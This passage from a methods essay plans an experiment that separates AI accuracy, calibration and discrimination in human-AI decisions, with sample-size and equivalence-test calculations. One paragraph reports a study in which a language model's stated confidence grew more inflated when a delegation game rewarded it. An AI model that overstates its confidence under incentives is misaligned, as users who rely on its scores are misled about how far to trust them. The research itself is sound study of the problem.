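The accuracy and discrimination explanations make the same predictions because recalibration does not change how the scores rank the recommendations. In the example, the AUC is 0.55 for the weak AI and 0.68 for the strong one, whether or not their scores are calibrated. A seventh group could see the weak AI's recommendations with scores that discriminate about as well as the strong AI's.

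The experimenter can create this version without changing any recommendations. Of the weak AI's 20 recommendations with the lower score, 9 are correct, and of the 20 with the higher score, 11 are correct. If the experimenter swaps the scores of three correct recommendations in the lower group with those of three wrong ones in the higher group, these numbers become 6 and 14. The calibrated scores are then 30% and 70%, and the AUC is 0.70. Because the recommendations are the same, the existing group that sees the weak AI without scores can serve as the comparison.

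The new scores should also be harmful if low accuracy causes the harm, but harmless or helpful if poor discrimination does. People can also gain more from them. Someone who is right 60% of the time can do no better than ignore the original weak AI, even with calibrated scores, because it is never more than 55% likely to be right. With the new scores, the same person could follow the recommendations marked 70%, ignore the others and be right 65% of the time.

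In practice, even a calibrated AI may discriminate poorly between its correct and incorrect answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on some datasets, a model's confidence had much the same distribution whether the model was right or wrong.

Two more groups would see underconfident scores, 10 points too low (35% and 45% with the weak AI, 45% and 75% with the strong one). Overconfidence raises both displayed confidence and calibration error, so either could explain its effect. Underconfident scores would help separate the two because they raise calibration error while lowering displayed confidence. If calibration error causes the harm, underconfident scores should hurt with both AIs. If people instead follow the AI more when it shows higher confidence, underconfident scores should help with the weak AI, by making people ignore it, and hurt with the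 strong one.

The underconfident strong AI and the overconfident weak AI both have a mean confidence of 60% and a calibration error of 0.10. Comparing them shows how people respond to a 20-point difference in accuracy when mean confidence is the same, although the strong AI's confidence scores are more spread out and err in the opposite direction.

#### How large should the miscalibration be?

An experiment that tests only one size of miscalibration could miss a threshold. Suppose someone is 60% sure of their own answer and takes the AI's confidence scores at face value. They would reject the less accurate half of the strong AI's recommendations if these were scored at 55%. Raising the score by 4 points would change nothing, but raising it by 6 would make them accept those recommendations, and raising it further would do no additional harm. Because people's confidence varies, the average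 effect would change more gradually, but not necessarily in proportion to the size of the error.

The experimenter could add groups that see scores 5 and 15 points too high. The strong AI's scores cannot rise by more than 15 points because its higher score is already 85%. Testing several sizes of error would also help interpret the study by Nizri and colleagues, who removed about 8 points of calibration error from their rain forecaster and found little change in behaviour.

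### Keeping everything else the same

All groups should judge the same 40 cases. In the 2023 experiment, each person saw 192 photographs drawn at random from 256, so the groups did not see exactly the same photographs. Fregosi and colleagues gave everyone the same puzzles but always paired each puzzle with the same kind of advice, and they recommend that future studies randomise the order of the questions.

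In the example, the strong AI is right on 28 of the 40 cases and the weak AI on 20. The simplest arrangement is to make the weak AI right on 20 of the same 28 cases, so that the two AIs differ on only eight cases and give identical recommendations on the other 32. The eight cases should be about as hard for people as the rest, and the experimenter should use a different eight for different participants. Otherwise the effect of accuracy could depend on a few unusual photographs.

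The experimenter can fix the number of correct recommendations at each score so that every participant receives exactly the intended accuracy, calibration and AUC. For the strong AI, 11 of the 20 recommendations in the lower half and 17 of the 20 in the higher half would be correct. The experimenter should confirm this from each participant's recorded session before analyzing their answers.

The display should also differ between groups only in the score. In the 2023 experiment, people who saw scores also saw the classifier's other likely answers. In the decisive experiment, every group would see one recommended answer, with or without a percentage beside it.

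#### Feedback

The experimenter should run each group with and without feedback. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues showed the correct answer after every photograph, while Li and colleagues gave no feedback in the experiment that found harm from miscalibration. If overconfidence does harm only without feedback, calibration matters mainly for new users and for tasks in which people rarely learn the outcome. Li and Steyvers point out that if people can learn to correct the AI's confidence scores themselves, developers could deploy less well-calibrated AIs without making decisions worse.

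Telling people how accurate the AI is would be a separate treatment, because it may change what they believe without changing what they do. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested this in a task where an AI advised people on whether someone in an image was over 21. Participants who were told about the AI's accuracy had more realistic beliefs about it, but overall they revised their judgments in much the same way as those who were not.

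The experiment should therefore measure beliefs separately from switching and joint accuracy. After the last case, participants could estimate how many of the AI's recommendations were correct at each score. Asking earlier might prompt them to think about calibration when they otherwise would not.

### How many people would it need?

The results of Li and colleagues give a starting point. People gained 4.7 points less from the overconfident AI than from the AI whose confidence matched its accuracy, and the standard deviation between people was about 7.7 points. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of people per group is approximately

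$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation and Δ is the difference to detect. This gives about 42 people per group, the number that Li and colleagues had.

Detecting an interaction takes more people because the estimate combines the random errors of four group averages instead of two. For a difference of the same size, *n* doubles to 85. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the size of an interaction also depends on its shape. The experimenter therefore has to decide which patterns the study should be able to detect.

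| Effect of overconfidence | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with one AI, tested alone | 4.7 points | 42 |
| Harm with one AI and equal benefit with the other | 9.4 points | 21 |
| Harm with one AI and no effect with the other | 4.7 points | 85 |
| Harm with one AI and 30% as much with the other | 3.3 points | 173 |
| Harm with one AI and half as much with the other | 2.3 points | 340 |

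Data Colada, a blog about research methods, makes the same calculation for the third and fourth rows. If a researcher adds a second factor that removes an effect completely but keeps the original group size, power for the interaction drops from 80% to 51%. If the second factor removes only 70% of the effect, each group must be four times as large to keep power at 80%.

The last row matches the rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). In a balanced experiment, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, the total sample must be 16 times as large. Here the total rises from about 85 people in two groups to 1,360 in four.

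These numbers depend heavily on the 4.7-point estimate, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 8.0 points. A simple comparison needs only 15 people per group if the true difference is 8.0 points, but about 475 if it is 1.4. The effect in the example may also be smaller, because a person who is right 60% of the time and takes the scores at face value would lose 2.5 points to overconfidence with either AI. Detecting that loss with one AI would take about 150 people per group.

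The formula also treats participants as the only source of random variation. Since everyone judges the same 40 cases, a few unusual cases could affect a whole group's results. Before recruiting, the experimenter should simulate the experiment many times, with differences between cases as well as between people, and count how often the planned analysis finds the effect.

#### Showing that an effect is absent

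Several of the predictions are of no effect, which a non-significant result is not enough to support. For example, the accuracy explanation predicts that overconfidence has no effect with either AI. Lakens (2017) recommends an equivalence test, in which the researcher sets lower and upper limits at the smallest effect that would matter in each direction, then runs one test of whether the true effect is above the lower limit and another of whether it is below the upper limit. Both tests pass if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

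The researcher must justify the limits before seeing the data. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains several ways to choose them. One possible choice is 2.3 points in either direction, half the effect that Li and colleagues found. A developer might want tighter limits, because recalibration takes so little effort that even a gain of 1 point could be worthwhile.

With limits of 2.3 points and no true effect, a simple comparison needs about 185 people per group for 80% power, and an interaction needs about 370. With 85 people per group, the 90% confidence interval for the interaction would extend about 2.7 points in each direction, which is too wide to fit between the limits whatever the result.

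A claim that calibration does matter should meet a similar standard, since a very large experiment could find a statistically significant effect that is too small to be important. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes how to plan both kinds of test using confidence intervals.

Nine groups of 370 would require 3,330 people, or 6,660 to run every group both with and without feedback. Li and Steyvers paid participants $6 for a half-hour session with 100 trials. At that rate, paying 6,660 participants would cost about $40,000. The experimenter could halve the initial cost by starting with the feedback version, which is closer to the 2023 experiment.

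Letting each person work with several AIs would further reduce the number of participants needed, but experience with one AI could affect how people treat the next. Someone who was just misled by one AI's confident errors may distrust the next AI even if it is calibrated.

### Has anyone run this experiment?

No study published by November 2026 appears to include all six groups. The closest is *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, which includes two of them (no scores and calibrated scores, both with an accurate classifier) and one of the extra groups with underconfident scores. The researchers specified their main analyses in advance.

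That experiment could not settle the reliance question because participants had no chance to revise their judgments after seeing the classifier's prediction. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one level of accuracy and do not know whether the results would hold for a less accurate model. Turning their study into the six-group experiment would require overconfident scores, a less accurate second classifier, and a chance for people to change their answers.

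The experiment by Capiola and colleagues comes closer in another way, because it varied both accuracy and confidence and measured performance. But in the earlier Air Force study it builds on, discrimination changed along with confidence. Measuring the display effect also requires a condition without confidence information, which neither study included.

### Are the combinations too artificial?

A critic could object that accuracy and calibration tend to improve together in real models, so people rarely use an AI that is inaccurate but well calibrated, or accurate but overconfident. The results of an experiment that varies the two separately might therefore not apply in practice.

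A developer who recalibrates a weak model ends up with one that is inaccurate but well calibrated, and needs to know in advance whether showing users its confidence scores will be safe. The developer cannot learn this from data on the usual combinations of accuracy and calibration, however realistic those data are.

Calibration can also change without a new model. *The Confidence Game* (2026) tested a language model on multiple-choice mathematics questions. When asked directly, the model had a mean confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 73%. When it answered within a delegation game, the game's incentives widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 points to 19. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, 87% were correct outside the game and 74% inside it, although their average confidence was almost the same. A user who had learned how far to trust those scores outside the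 game would trust them too much inside it.

The model's discrimination also worsened in the game, with the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers falling from 29 points to 14. Comparing people using the model in the two settings would therefore confound calibration with discrimination, which is a reason to use an artificial experiment.

Developers can also choose between several confidence signals for the same decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) compared three signals for the same 554 moves that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative puzzle. Accuracy was therefore the same for each signal, but calibration and discrimination differed. Asking the model separately for its belief gave the best combination of the two. Like the experimenter, a product team would be choosing between these signals with accuracy already fixed.

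The objection is more convincing when it concerns particular values. An AI with an AUC of 0.99, or one that is always wrong, may produce behaviour that no real system would. The example avoids this by using miscalibration of 10 points and AUCs between 0.55 and 0.70, which are within the range researchers have found in real models. Scripted errors can still look unnatural, so the wrong recommendations should come from a real classifier where possible.

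### What could a field study add?

A study with a deployed model could test whether the results hold for people doing their own work. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, notes that the studies of confidence it covers used only simulated AI systems. None of them directly compared different ways of expressing confidence, such as words and numbers.

A company could randomly assign its users to see a model's original scores, recalibrated scores or no scores, while everyone receives recommendations from the same model. This would isolate the effect of recalibration. The company could add the other three groups when it releases a more accurate version, by randomly keeping some users on the old one for a while. Comparing the versions would isolate the effect of accuracy less well, because they would probably also differ in discrimination and in which errors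 they make.

The field study could also last for months. Laboratory participants typically see between 20 and 200 recommendations, but a radiologist or loan officer might see thousands and have time to learn what the scores mean. But they may learn the outcome late, or only in some cases. For example, a bank finds out whether a loan it approved was repaid, but not whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

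Measuring joint accuracy would require independent experts to review a random sample of cases without knowing what the AI recommended. Measuring switching would be harder, because most workplaces do not record what a person thought before seeing the advice. Asking for a first answer in every case would change the way people work, so the company might ask in only a small share of cases.

Real assistants also explain their answers, and the explanations may matter more than the confidence scores. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched, and its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. A laboratory experiment without explanations could therefore overestimate the importance of calibration in these assistants. The company could check this by randomly showing or hiding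 the explanations along with the scores.

Some of the nine groups should be tested only in the laboratory. A hospital could compare a model's existing overconfident scores with recalibrated ones, since the only change is that some users get corrected scores, but it could not responsibly make a calibrated model overconfident to see whether doctors make more mistakes.
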